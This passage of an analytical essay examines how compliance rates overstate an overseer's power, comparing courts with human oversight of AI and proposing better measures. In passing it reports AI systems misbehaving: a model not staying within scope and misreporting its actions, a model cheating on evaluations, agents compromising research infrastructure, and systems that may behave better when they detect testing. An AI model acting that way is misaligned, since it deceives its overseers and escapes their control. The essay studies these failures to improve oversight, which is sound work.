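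Agreement with the program probably explains less of the low rate of changes. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent concluded that the system should change. A counsellor could dislike the system and still accept a particular result, but with this much dissatisfaction, one would expect counsellors to change more than six results in every thousand.

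The override rate also missed some of the counsellors' influence, because they could affect the result through the answers they entered, without changing it afterwards. The form offered 22 reasons why a person might struggle to find work, and homelessness was not among them. One counsellor recorded homeless people under "too much competition" or "lack of job search skills and self-presentation", depending on what she thought the real obstacle was. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the program calculated. Some of this influence did the unemployed no good.

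The most effective check came from outside the job centres, so a count of only counsellors' overrides would have left it out. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the program could use. The government then moved to abolish the profiling by December 2019.

### Instructions that operators give up

Suppose an operator, meaning a business or person who builds a product on an AI model, gives a customer service system ten standing instructions. The system follows eight of them in 99 percent of conversations and the other two in 60 percent, for an average of about 91 percent. If the operator deletes those two instructions, the average rises to 99 percent, even though the system is no more obedient than before.

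An operator may delete an instruction because the system keeps ignoring it, much as a court may stop issuing orders it expects the government to ignore. But the operator may also delete an instruction because the model wasn't able to follow it, such as a demand to settle every complaint in under 50 words, or because ordinary software now enforces the rule. For example, instead of telling the system never to refund more than $100, the operator can cut off its access to larger refunds. This is good engineering and gives the operator more control, but a list of current instructions doesn't show whether the operator did this or gave up.

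Usage data offer only indirect evidence on how common this is. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic examined, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. People may give agents this work because agents follow instructions well when programming, because programmers adopted them first, or because errors in code are easy to catch. Whatever the reason, a compliance rate that pools all uses will largely describe programming, so a hospital or bank can learn little from it.

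Some of the tasks that people withhold from AI may be easy. Anthropic thinks its models could already handle more independence than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But if the company is right, some of the missing instructions would have been easy to follow, and leaving them out lowers the recorded rate of compliance.

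### Models that stay in the laboratory

Developers test a model before release and can withhold it if it does badly. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions.

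NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Astra had improved in one respect, giving up less often when a task became hard. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain also said that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the article does not identify.

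Figures for released models exclude the models that failed the developer's release test. Suppose a developer builds five models that stay within their authorised scope in 99, 98, 97, 90 and 80 percent of tasks, and releases those above 95 percent. The released models average 98 percent, while all five average about 93. The higher figure is right for a customer, who can only use the released models, but it overstates how reliably the developer can build a model that respects its limits.

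Withholding a bad model is sound practice. It makes the record of released models look better, but it also protects the public, who never use the model. Judicial avoidance offers no such protection, because the government can carry on as before when a court declines a case. The Free Press Journal calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. If that is right, the figures for released models may be missing few failures of this kind, or developers may seldom set a standard that their models fail.

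Testing a model before release gives incomplete protection, because the model can act in the world during the tests. Rai notes that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database. A record limited to released models would omit such an incident.

A release test can also overstate the reliability of the models that pass it. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 100 tasks each, and every version has a true 95 percent chance of staying within scope on any task. By luck, the best version will score about 98 percent on average. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the figure overstates its reliability by about three percentage points. Testing the chosen version again on new tasks would remove this error.

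### Runs in which the model broke the rules

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat tests in which the model cheats. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that independently tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup.

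METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, whereas counting the same runs as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that METR got 71 hours by discarding those runs.

To see why the treatment matters so much, suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks. It cheats on ten, completes six honestly and fails four honestly.

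| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 6 of 20 (30%) | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard the runs | 6 of 10 (60%) | About 71 hours |
| Count as success | 16 of 20 (80%) | Over 270 hours |

Discarding the runs doubles the success rate in the example, so it is not a neutral choice. It also throws away information. METR lost data from several of its longest tasks, and the confidence interval around its 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

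These figures measure what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, not whether people can control it, but a study of obedience would face the same choice. If researchers measured how often a model stops when told to, but first discarded every run in which it had broken a rule, they would probably remove the runs in which it was least likely to stop.

Unfavourable results could also be left out at publication. OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. The post still included the finding about cheating.

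### Promises that a developer can rewrite

Governments, customers and the public also oversee a developer's own conduct, but the developer wrote many of the rules they can hold it to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets out how the company promises to manage the risks of its models. The version adopted in February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards.

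Suppose a company keeps nine of its ten commitments and then withdraws the tenth. Its compliance rate rises from 90 to 100 percent, even though its behavior hasn't changed. If it then withdraws a commitment it has never broken, the rate stays at 100 percent, but the company can no longer breach that commitment. The remaining commitments may require little more than the company would have done anyway, as the whaling quotas did.

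A pledge to pause is easy to keep while no model is dangerous enough to trigger it. It becomes hard to keep when such a model is close and competitors are close behind, so a company that drops the pledge before then avoids its hardest test. But a company may also sincerely conclude that pausing alone would do no good, because less careful rivals would carry on. In September 2026 Anthropic's leaders urged AI companies in general to slow down. That is consistent with a belief in joint restraint, but also with avoidance, because a company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up little until the others agree.

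Anyone who has the old and new versions of a published policy can at least see what the company removed. Counting each removed promise as a missing case would correct part of the record, but it would not show whether the company would have kept that promise.

Developers also sometimes show restraint they have not promised. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of some of its most capable models while it strengthened their safeguards. The pause counts as compliance if one of OpenAI's written commitments required it. Otherwise it would be missing from a record of kept promises, even though OpenAI probably gave up more by pausing than developers gave up by keeping many of the promises in that record.

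## Would the distortion grow as AI becomes more capable?

The distortion would grow if more capable systems made some demands too hard to check or too burdensome to insist on, and people stopped making them. The compliance rate could stay level while people's control shrank. Nobody has shown this happening across AI oversight as a whole. The closest observed parallel is in how software companies check their code, and much of the rest of the argument is prediction.

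### Withdrawing the hopeless demands

Suppose people make 100 equally important demands of an AI system, and it obeys 75 percent of them. As the system becomes more capable and people rely on it more, 20 of the demands become hopeless, and later 60 do. People withdraw the hopeless ones, and the system keeps obeying 75 percent of the rest.

| Hopeless demands | Demands still made | Demands obeyed | Reported rate | Rate if people kept making all 100 and recorded every failure | Rate if they counted the hopeless ones as obeyed |
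|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 75% | 30% | 90% |

The number of obeyed demands falls from 75 to 60 to 30, but the reported rate stays the same. The last column applies when demands are hopeless because nobody can check them. If people keep making these demands and assume obedience unless they find a breach, the reported rate rises to 90 percent even though the system obeys only 30.

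Better obedience on the remaining demands can make up for a small loss. With 80 demands left, the system would have to obey about 94 percent of them to bring the total obeyed back to 75. With 40 left, even perfect obedience would not be enough. But people can ask more of a more capable system, and adding 60 new demands to those 40, all obeyed at the usual rate, would restore the total. Whether this would restore people's control depends on what the new demands are, since 60 requests for progress reports would not replace the ability to stop the system.

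### Dependence without defiance

People might give up demands because they have come to depend on AI, or because they are no longer needed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and markets serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy and because states and markets need them. A state needs its citizens' taxes and labour, and it needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. A state that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect on a much larger scale if it replaces most human work.

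Human overseers could then become as weak as a court without losing any formal powers. For example, elections and oversight boards might continue while politicians relied on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully pursues the goals people gave it. The compliance rate could stay near 100 percent throughout, because no system would have to defy anyone. The argument about courts requires people to foresee defiance, but here they might drop a demand simply because insisting on it would make their company or country less competitive.

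Even effective constraint could miss part of the loss. Culture shapes what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce more and more of it. If people stop wanting to decide some question for themselves, they may no longer see grounds to intervene, and the question would no longer be counted among the eligible cases either.

All of this is a forecast, and other scholars contest it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, AI might never replace enough human work to make citizens unnecessary. Dependence on AI could still grow somewhat as more people adopted existing systems.

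### Code review at one company

Programmers usually submit each change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged. AI tools can write changes much faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year, and the company met it in ten months. By then AI had written about 90 percent of the changes.

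The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The company's main measure of success, merged changes, did not reflect these declines. The share of proposed changes that the company accepted stayed about the same, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly.

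This resembles the example, except that the number of obeyed demands falls in the example, while the number of changes people reviewed at the company rose. For every 100 changes the company produced in early 2025, people reviewed 89 and skipped 11. By April 2026, those 100 changes had become about 310, of which people reviewed roughly 211 and skipped 99. The number of changes that no person reviewed therefore grew about ninefold.

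It is also unclear whether people skipped the harder cases. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as written by AI were no less likely to get a human review. This suggests that reviewers were short of time rather than avoiding the AI's work in particular, so the main loss may have been in review coverage. They found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures could miss defects that take longer to appear. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

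Open-source projects show a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined code review at 224 organisations with public AI projects. People kept reviewing about 80 percent of the changes with no detectable AI involvement, excluding those from accounts that submit changes in bulk. But by June 2026, their comments per line on these changes had fallen to 46 percent of the early-2024 rate. For changes with detectable AI involvement, comments per line were at 36 percent of the early-2024 rate.

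Anyone who tracked only the 80 percent would have concluded that oversight was steady. But comments are a rough measure of attention. The median regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code, so fewer comments per line doesn't necessarily mean fewer comments overall.

Some companies have openly stopped requiring human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A company with this rule can't record a missing human review as a failure, because it no longer requires one.

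Dropping a demand like this doesn't necessarily mean giving up control. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that instead of judging every change, people can judge the design decisions and specifications that software then checks each change against. These are far fewer and change less often. If the automated check works, one approved specification could constrain thousands of changes, and counting human demands would overstate the loss of control. The paper labels this argument as opinion, and it depends on the specification covering whatever might go wrong.

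### Courts, developers and customers

How well the comparison with courts holds depends on who the overseer is. The company that builds a model has powers that no court has, while a business that only uses the model has few of them.

| | Court facing a government | Developer overseeing its model | Business using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to force a change | Little, since officials carry out its orders | Can retrain the model or shut it down | Can restrict its access or stop using it |
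| Chance to repeat a case | None | Can run the same test thousands of times | Some, if it has the time and skill |
| Reasons an order fails | Refusal, error or incapacity | Usually open to investigation | Often hard to find out |
| Costs of insisting | Lost authority, possible retaliation | Delayed research and lost revenue | Unfinished work |

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down its computing service for training and restored it with significant new restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for release. A court has no such power to close a ministry, rebuild its offices and reopen it under stricter rules.

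Developers can also test demands that they would never make in ordinary use. A court can't order a government to give up power just to see whether it would, but a developer can tell a model to abandon a nearly finished task and repeat the test with small variations. If the model disobeys 1 percent of the time, 300 independent runs have about a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one failure. However, a system that can tell when it is being tested may obey more in tests than in use. The results would then overstate compliance because the system chose when to obey, rather than because the overseer chose which demands to make.

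Many failures also occur because the AI can't do the task. OpenAI found that over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Its agents became more successful over that period. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

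People who dropped a demand because the system could not meet it may make it again when the system improves. Suppose 20 of the 60 hopeless demands in the example become feasible again. People now make 60 demands and the system obeys 45, up from 30. The compliance rate is still 75 percent, so it doesn't reflect this gain or the earlier loss. Greater capability can therefore reduce the distortion when the system was unable to do the work, but it may increase the distortion when people can't check the work.

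As in the earlier model of a court, an overseer that avoids demands likely to fail will get a compliance record that overstates its power, whatever would make them fail. This holds even if an AI system, unlike a government that wants to keep its power, has no interest in resisting anyone. Motive matters more for what happens after a failure, since a government that gets away with ignoring one ruling has reason to try again.

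### Tools for checking

AI could also make more demands practical by doing some of the checking. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code for defects. After applying this check to past work, Anthropic concluded that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, so the company demanded one kind of check far more often as it relaxed another.

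Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, give other reasons for optimism. AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, and companies can monitor them continuously in a way that employees would not accept. But a company that can check more may decide that doing so costs too much. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves. They call the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved the "oversight gap", which can widen even as oversight tools improve.

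The automated checker may also share the blind spots of the system it checks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that using AI to verify AI can then create false confidence. In the example, people's estimate of compliance would move from the reported rate towards the one in the last column, as they count demands as obeyed because the checker found nothing wrong.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how well weaker systems could supervise stronger ones in four games. It assumes a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91 percent. Even with the best number of intermediate supervisors, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game but only 10 percent in a game about code with hidden backdoors. The success rates fell further for stronger systems. The games are simplified, but the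 results suggest that automated checking may work much better for some demands than for others.

### The cost of insisting

A demand can be easy to check and still be too burdensome to enforce. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists effort, delay, money and reputation among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible. Intervening becomes harder on all four counts when people rely on a system and have no ready replacement.

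OpenAI's researchers are coming to rely on AI in this way. Before June 2026, their agents ran for fewer total hours than the researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Several teams that held regular sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one team ended its sessions. If OpenAI switched off the agents, researchers would lose their help and find less human help available.

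People may also lose the skill to check the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging. The experiments did not test experienced overseers over several years, so their loss of skill remains a forecast.

OpenAI's restrictions over the summer suggest that insisting on limits was still practical. On August 7, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. The following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent, but increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Researchers could therefore keep most of the hardware busy, which made the restriction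 easier to maintain and meant that it slowed the company's overall research less than the 59.2 percent drop suggests.

This evidence is of little use for judging the disruption to customers, since Astra had not yet been released when the restrictions began. Even a short shutdown might be much more disruptive for a hospital that had built its scheduling around a model. The evidence is also self-selected. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

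Competition could make strict oversight even more of a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies with strict human oversight will lose ground to those that give AI more freedom. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* similarly argues from economic theory that each company has reason to deploy unverified work, even though this leaves everyone with too little verification. There is some evidence of pressure to use AI. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase, according to He and colleagues, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools. But this doesn't show pressure to reduce oversight, because an employer can require staff both to use AI and to check the results.

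The evidence from AI developers' behaviour is mixed. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was already urging an industry-wide pause in June, which fits the view that a company would lose too much by pausing alone. But OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer without waiting for its rivals. Because that pause was short and followed a serious security incident, it is weak evidence of how long OpenAI would hold back if a rival were about to overtake it.

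## How could an overseer's power be measured instead?

A compliance rate is easy to calculate because it requires only a list of orders and a record of what happened to each. A better measure also needs information about cases where the overseer gave no order. Researchers already collect some of this information for courts, but several of the most useful methods are still proposals.

### A range instead of a single rate

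One weak court in the earlier model ruled in 50 of 100 eligible cases, and the government obeyed 37.5 of its orders on average, a compliance rate of 75 percent. The court's effective reach, meaning the number of eligible cases in which the government would obey an order, is between 37.5 and 87.5. The lower figure applies if the government would have defied every order the court withheld, and the higher figure applies if it would have obeyed them all.

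If a court has N eligible cases, issues orders in n of them and is obeyed in o, its reach is at least o and at most o + (N − n). The width of this range is N − n, the number of cases the court avoided.

| Court in the earlier model | Compliance rate | Lowest possible reach | Highest possible reach | Highest reach if avoided cases are no easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 100 orders | 75% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
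| Weak, 50 orders | 75% | 37.5 | 87.5 | 75 |
| Weak, 20 orders | 90% | 18 | 98 | 90 |

In the model, the weak court's true reach is 50, which falls within both of its ranges. The ranges are wide, but a researcher can narrow them by assuming the government would have obeyed withheld orders no more often than issued ones. The top of the range then falls to the compliance rate, so taking a 75 percent rate at face value means choosing the highest figure this assumption allows. The assumption fails if a court avoids easy cases, for example because it fears an override by Congress rather than defiance by officials.

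Reach also differs from effective constraint, because a government may obey an order to do what it had already planned. In the newspaper example, the ministry obeyed eight orders and the court postponed ten hearings, so the court's reach was between 8 and 18 of the 20 papers, or 40 to 90 percent. The court changed the ministry's conduct in 30 percent of cases, which is below this range. Subtracting the three papers that the ministry had already decided to reopen from both ends of the range gives 5 to 15 of the 20, or 25 to 75 percent, which includes 30 percent. But a researcher would need evidence of the ministry's earlier plans to make this correction.

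The method also needs a count of eligible cases, and people disagree about which cases to include. If 50 more people had good claims but never sued, the first court's reach would be between 37.5 and 137.5 of 150 cases, or 25 to 92 percent. Researchers would do best to publish the range under both a strict and a generous count. Statisticians use the same calculation for surveys with missing replies, but using it for compliance with courts is a proposal.

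### Finding the violations

Even the bottom of the range depends on knowing which orders the government obeyed. Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, describe how hard it was to determine this for roughly 25,000 petitions from people in immigration detention. The federal courts' filing system has no code for a violated order, and judges use different words for the same failure. Some repeat the order or threaten contempt, while others give the government more time.

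Pompilio and Wittes first searched a database of dockets, the running lists of filings in each case, for terms that suggested a violation. They then had Claude collect the full text of the dockets, compare cases with and without known violations, and build new searches from the vocabulary of the cases with violations. The new searches found cases that the first had missed, and within days Pompilio and Wittes had added 56 to their original 300. But the new searches were narrower and missed cases that the first had caught. A person still had to check the results of both methods.

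They knew of no reliable way to find every violation with a manageable amount of work, and they urged the federal courts to keep the data themselves. The same difficulties make it hard to compare places. The federal court district that includes Sacramento had the third-highest number of violations in their data, but they could not tell whether the government behaved worse there or their searches picked up more of the district's cases.

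A random audit could estimate how common violations are without finding them all. Suppose researchers drew 500 of the 25,000 petitions at random, read every document in each case, and found violations in 15. Their estimate would be that 3 percent of all the petitions, or 750, involved a violation, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 375 to 1,125. They could also count the orders in the sample and use that number as the denominator for a compliance rate. Many violations in New Jersey left no trace on the docket, and the audit would miss violations like these unless the researchers also contacted the detainees' lawyers.

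Researchers have systematically tracked compliance with court orders in Colombia, where people can use a procedure called the tutela to ask a judge for quick protection of their fundamental rights. Staton (2017), in *Scientific Protocol*, reports that authorities failed to comply in about 30 percent of the cases in a study conducted with the country's Constitutional Court. Colombians bring nearly 400,000 tutela cases a year and judges find a violation in about half, so Staton and his collaborators estimate that authorities violate orders in about 60,000 cases a year. Such tracking makes the compliance rate much more reliable, but it covers only the orders that judges issued.

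The same limit applies to the framework for measuring obedience in Kapiszewski and Taylor's *Compliance*. They also point out that compliance can affect how judges decide later cases, and how independent and powerful courts become. A court that is defied one year may demand less the next, and its compliance rate may then recover. Researchers who follow a court over time should track its demands as well as its compliance rate.

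### A simulation with known answers

Selection can also distort the standard researchers use to judge obedience. During the twentieth century, the US Supreme Court reversed about 60 percent of the cases it heard, while the federal courts of appeals reversed about 30 percent in their published decisions. The political scientists Jonathan Kastellec and Jeffrey Lax give this example in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics* (2008). They think the rates differ probably because the justices pick cases they want to reverse, while appeals judges hear many routine ones.

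To study whether lower courts obey the Supreme Court, researchers often use the Court's own decisions to estimate how much each fact counts, such as whether the police searched a home or had a warrant. They then predict how the Court would have decided other cases, and treat a lower court's decision as non-compliance if it differs from the prediction. Klein and Hume used this method in 2003 and found non-compliance in 21 percent of the cases they studied. But when Kastellec and Lax looked at those supposed violations, they found that in 42 percent of them the judges had ruled against their own ideological leanings. It is hard to see why judges would defy the Supreme Court to reach a result they disliked.

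Kastellec and Lax built a simulation in which they knew the right answers, to test whether case selection could produce such errors. They took a random sample of appeals court decisions about police searches from 1960 to 1990 and copied it ten times to make a pool of 12,610 cases. They chose the weight their imaginary Supreme Court gave to each fact, then used these weights to generate the outcome the Court would want in each case.

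The imaginary Court then selected 300 cases. In one version it chose them all at random. In seven others it chose about 180 at random and about 120 by a rule, such as taking cases that could go either way. Kastellec and Lax estimated the weights from the 300 cases alone, used them to predict the outcomes of all the others, and checked the predictions against the true outcomes. They repeated this 1,000 times for each version.

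They assumed that the lower courts obeyed perfectly, so every wrong prediction would make an obedient court look disobedient. With random selection, this happened in about 19 percent of cases, nearly as many as the 21 percent that Klein and Hume had found, because the facts made an outcome likely but not certain. The average error was about 30 percent when the Court favoured cases whose outcomes went against what the facts suggested, and about 53 percent when it favoured only those with liberal outcomes. Across all the versions, the error ranged from 18 to 72 percent. A researcher who guessed a conservative outcome every time would have been wrong in 25 percent of cases.

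Nobody knows which selection rule the real justices follow, so these figures show only how large the error could be. They may be too low, because most of the cases in every version were selected at random. Selection here makes obedient courts look disobedient, so the error runs in the opposite direction to the one in a weak court's compliance rate. Researchers therefore can't correct for selection by lowering every compliance rate.

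Kastellec and Lax suggest four remedies. Researchers can model how the Court selects cases, or at least add a random sample of the cases it rejected. They can start from laws instead of cases. They can work out which way selection would bias a result, and put more trust in findings in the opposite direction. Or they can study what the opinions require instead of recording only who won.

### Cases the court did not choose

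Harvey and Friedman have already used the second of these remedies by tracking federal laws whether or not anyone challenged them. One could do the same with executive orders, dismissals of officials or cancelled grants. Legal experts would rate a random sample of these acts for lawfulness without knowing what any court had decided, and researchers would record what happened to each one. This would give an estimate of the eligible cases that doesn't depend on who sued.

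The method needs a complete list of government acts, which is easier to get for statutes than for informal decisions. Because courts review few laws, even a long list may include only a few dozen acts that a court has ruled on. The list also leaves out plans that the government dropped before adopting them. Comparing early drafts of bills with the final versions could recover some of these plans, as it did for the French nationalisations, but governments seldom publish their drafts.

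Courts that must decide the cases people bring are another source of evidence, but researchers also need to record the cases these courts dismiss, such as *Naim v. Naim*.

Random assignment can show how often a government would obey the orders that a cautious judge withholds. Many American trial courts assign cases to judges at random. Suppose two judges each receive 100 randomly assigned cases. The cautious judge issues 40 orders and the government obeys 36, or 90 percent. The bolder judge issues 70 and the government obeys 54, or 77 percent. If the bolder judge issues orders in every kind of case where the cautious judge would, the 30 extra orders account for 18 of the obeyed ones, so the government obeyed only 60 percent of the orders that the cautious judge would have withheld.

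This comparison needs many cases. It fails if officials treat the two judges differently, for example by resisting a judge known for boldness whatever the order says, or if the bolder judge makes more legal mistakes. Economists use similar comparisons to study bail and prison sentences, but using them to study a government's compliance is only a proposal.

Studying a random sample of Supreme Court rulings protects against researchers' preference for famous disputes, but it can't account for rulings that the Court never made. Early research on the Court's impact, for example, concentrated on subjects such as school desegregation, where resistance seemed greatest, and so probably found more non-compliance than a wider study would have. In *Strategic Defiance and Compliance in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Westerland, Segal and colleagues drew 500 Supreme Court cases at random and examined more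 than 10,000 later decisions in which appeals courts dealt with them.

### Deep demands and softened orders

Researchers can also give more weight to orders that require more. Suppose a government obeys eight small orders and defies two large ones, so its compliance rate is 80 percent. If a large order counts six times as much as a small one, the weighted rate is only 40 percent. If it counts twice as much, the rate is 67 percent.

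The result depends so heavily on the weights that it is safer to report separate rates for small and large orders. People who don't know whether the government obeyed should score how demanding each order was, since knowing that the government defied an order may lead them to rate it as more demanding. Downs and colleagues' scores for environmental agreements were an early, crude attempt to measure depth.

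A score for depth should include the effort of obeying as well as how unwelcome the result is, because political controversy is a poor measure of depth. Earlier studies concluded that lower-court judges quickly adopt even controversial new doctrines. *Judicial Resistance and Legal Change* challenges this with examples of judges who kept applying overturned law, and finds such resistance especially common when the new law takes more work to apply than the old.

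To measure how much a court softened its orders, a researcher needs to compare each order with the legal finding behind it. The researcher would record what the finding could have supported, what the court ordered, when the court could first have ruled, and any later extension or narrowing of the order. The plaintiffs' request gives a rough baseline, but some plaintiffs ask for too much as a bargaining tactic, and others ask for too little because they expect the court to be timid.

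The ledger should record fear as the reason for a softer order only with further evidence, since judges may want to leave room for local knowledge. Researchers already code how clear orders are, as in *Rational Remedies*, but a full ledger of what courts could have ordered is a proposal. Withdrawn orders would be the hardest to record, because a judge may abandon a draft before anyone outside the court sees it.

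### A reporting form for human oversight of AI

Companies that develop or use AI have an advantage over people who study courts, because their systems can log every action. They could use those logs to report the cases that a compliance rate leaves out.

| Item | What the company would report | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | The share of all actions that a person examined, with automatic approvals counted separately | People may click "approve" without reading |
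| Objections raised | The share of reviewed actions that people refused or changed, and the problems auditors found in a random sample of the rest | Few objections may simply mean few problems |
| Costly instructions tested | How often the system obeyed instructions that were hard to follow, such as abandoning a nearly finished task | The system may recognise the test |
| Instructions dropped | Each standing instruction withdrawn since the last report, with the reason | The company may give a flattering reason |
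| Models not released | Results on the same tests for models the company withheld | The company may stop testing a bad model early to keep it off the form |

Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions in a month. People review 2,000 of them and object to 60, all with good reason. The system obeys every objection, so its compliance rate is 100 percent. Auditors then check a random 500 of the 8,000 unreviewed actions and find ten that someone should have stopped, which suggests about 160 among all the unreviewed actions. They also check 500 of the 1,940 actions that people approved and find five more, which suggests about 19 among all the approved actions. By these estimates, people should have stopped about 239 actions and stopped 60 of them, or about 25 percent.

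The first two lines of the form are enough for this calculation. They are little evidence of whether the system would obey an instruction that conflicted with its task, so the company should report the results of tests with such instructions separately. If it ran only 20 of these tests and the system obeyed every time, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The form should therefore give the number of tests as well as the rate.

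The line on dropped instructions needs to give the reason each one was dropped, because a list alone doesn't show whether ordinary software now enforces the rule or the company gave up on it. A business that only uses a model can fill in the first four lines, but it depends on the developer for the last.

The complete form is only a proposal, but companies already publish some of what it would contain. Anthropic has reported how often Claude Code's users approve requests and how many testers refused a planted dangerous command. OpenAI has explained in general terms why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But both companies chose what to disclose, and a company that filled in the whole form alone might look worse than rivals that published nothing. A common form, with outside auditors drawing the samples, would reduce this problem but not remove it, since companies could still disagree about what counts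 as one action or as a separate model.

### What measurement can cost

The most direct way to learn whether a government would obey a withheld order is to issue it, but a weak court could lose a lot by doing so. Take the court in the earlier model, which gains 1 from each obeyed order and loses 4 from each defied one. It gains 18 and loses 8 from its 20 ordinary orders, for a net gain of 10. If it then issued ten test orders at random from the 80 cases it had avoided, the government would obey about four and defy six. The court's net loss from the test would be about 20, twice what it had gained from its ordinary orders.

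Testing an overseer's power could also change it, because officials who get away with ignoring one order may be readier to ignore the next. Judges face a similar danger when they punish disobedience, because frequent sanctions might stop officials from seeing it as a serious offence. The Regulatory Review reports that Parrillo searched thousands of cases and found more than 80 opinions holding US agencies or their officials in contempt, but only 12 cases in which judges tried to fine an agency. Parrillo suggests that judges use sanctions sparingly, partly to maintain the impression that non-compliance is "rare and deviant".

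A good measurement requires counting violations, but a thorough count could destroy that impression. The count could also help the courts by making disobedience easier for the public to notice. The outcome depends on whether people who learn of widespread disobedience become angry or start to accept it.

In *Public Reactions to Noncompliance with Judicial Orders* (2021), Ryan Carlin and colleagues tested this with three online survey experiments in Colombia. Everyone in the first experiment read a short description of the tutela, including that the law requires authorities to obey the judge. A control group read nothing more. The other groups also read that authorities had failed to comply in almost 30 percent of cases. Some of these groups read one further fact that might excuse the failures or make them seem worse: that many orders were vague, that many were expensive to carry out, or that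 many of the people the orders protected had only a primary education.

Respondents rated the level of non-compliance from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 7 (totally acceptable). They could also donate some of their survey reward points, which they could otherwise exchange for gifts, towards publicizing the results. This tested whether they would give up something of value as well as express disapproval.

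The control group's average rating was 2.6, and neither the 30 percent figure nor any of the additional facts made a statistically significant difference. People in every group found the non-compliance highly unacceptable, so there was no sign that publishing the rate made non-compliance seem normal. But publishing it didn't make people more willing to donate either. Many respondents may not have paid much attention, since only 53 percent of those who read just the 30 percent figure could pick it out from a list afterwards.

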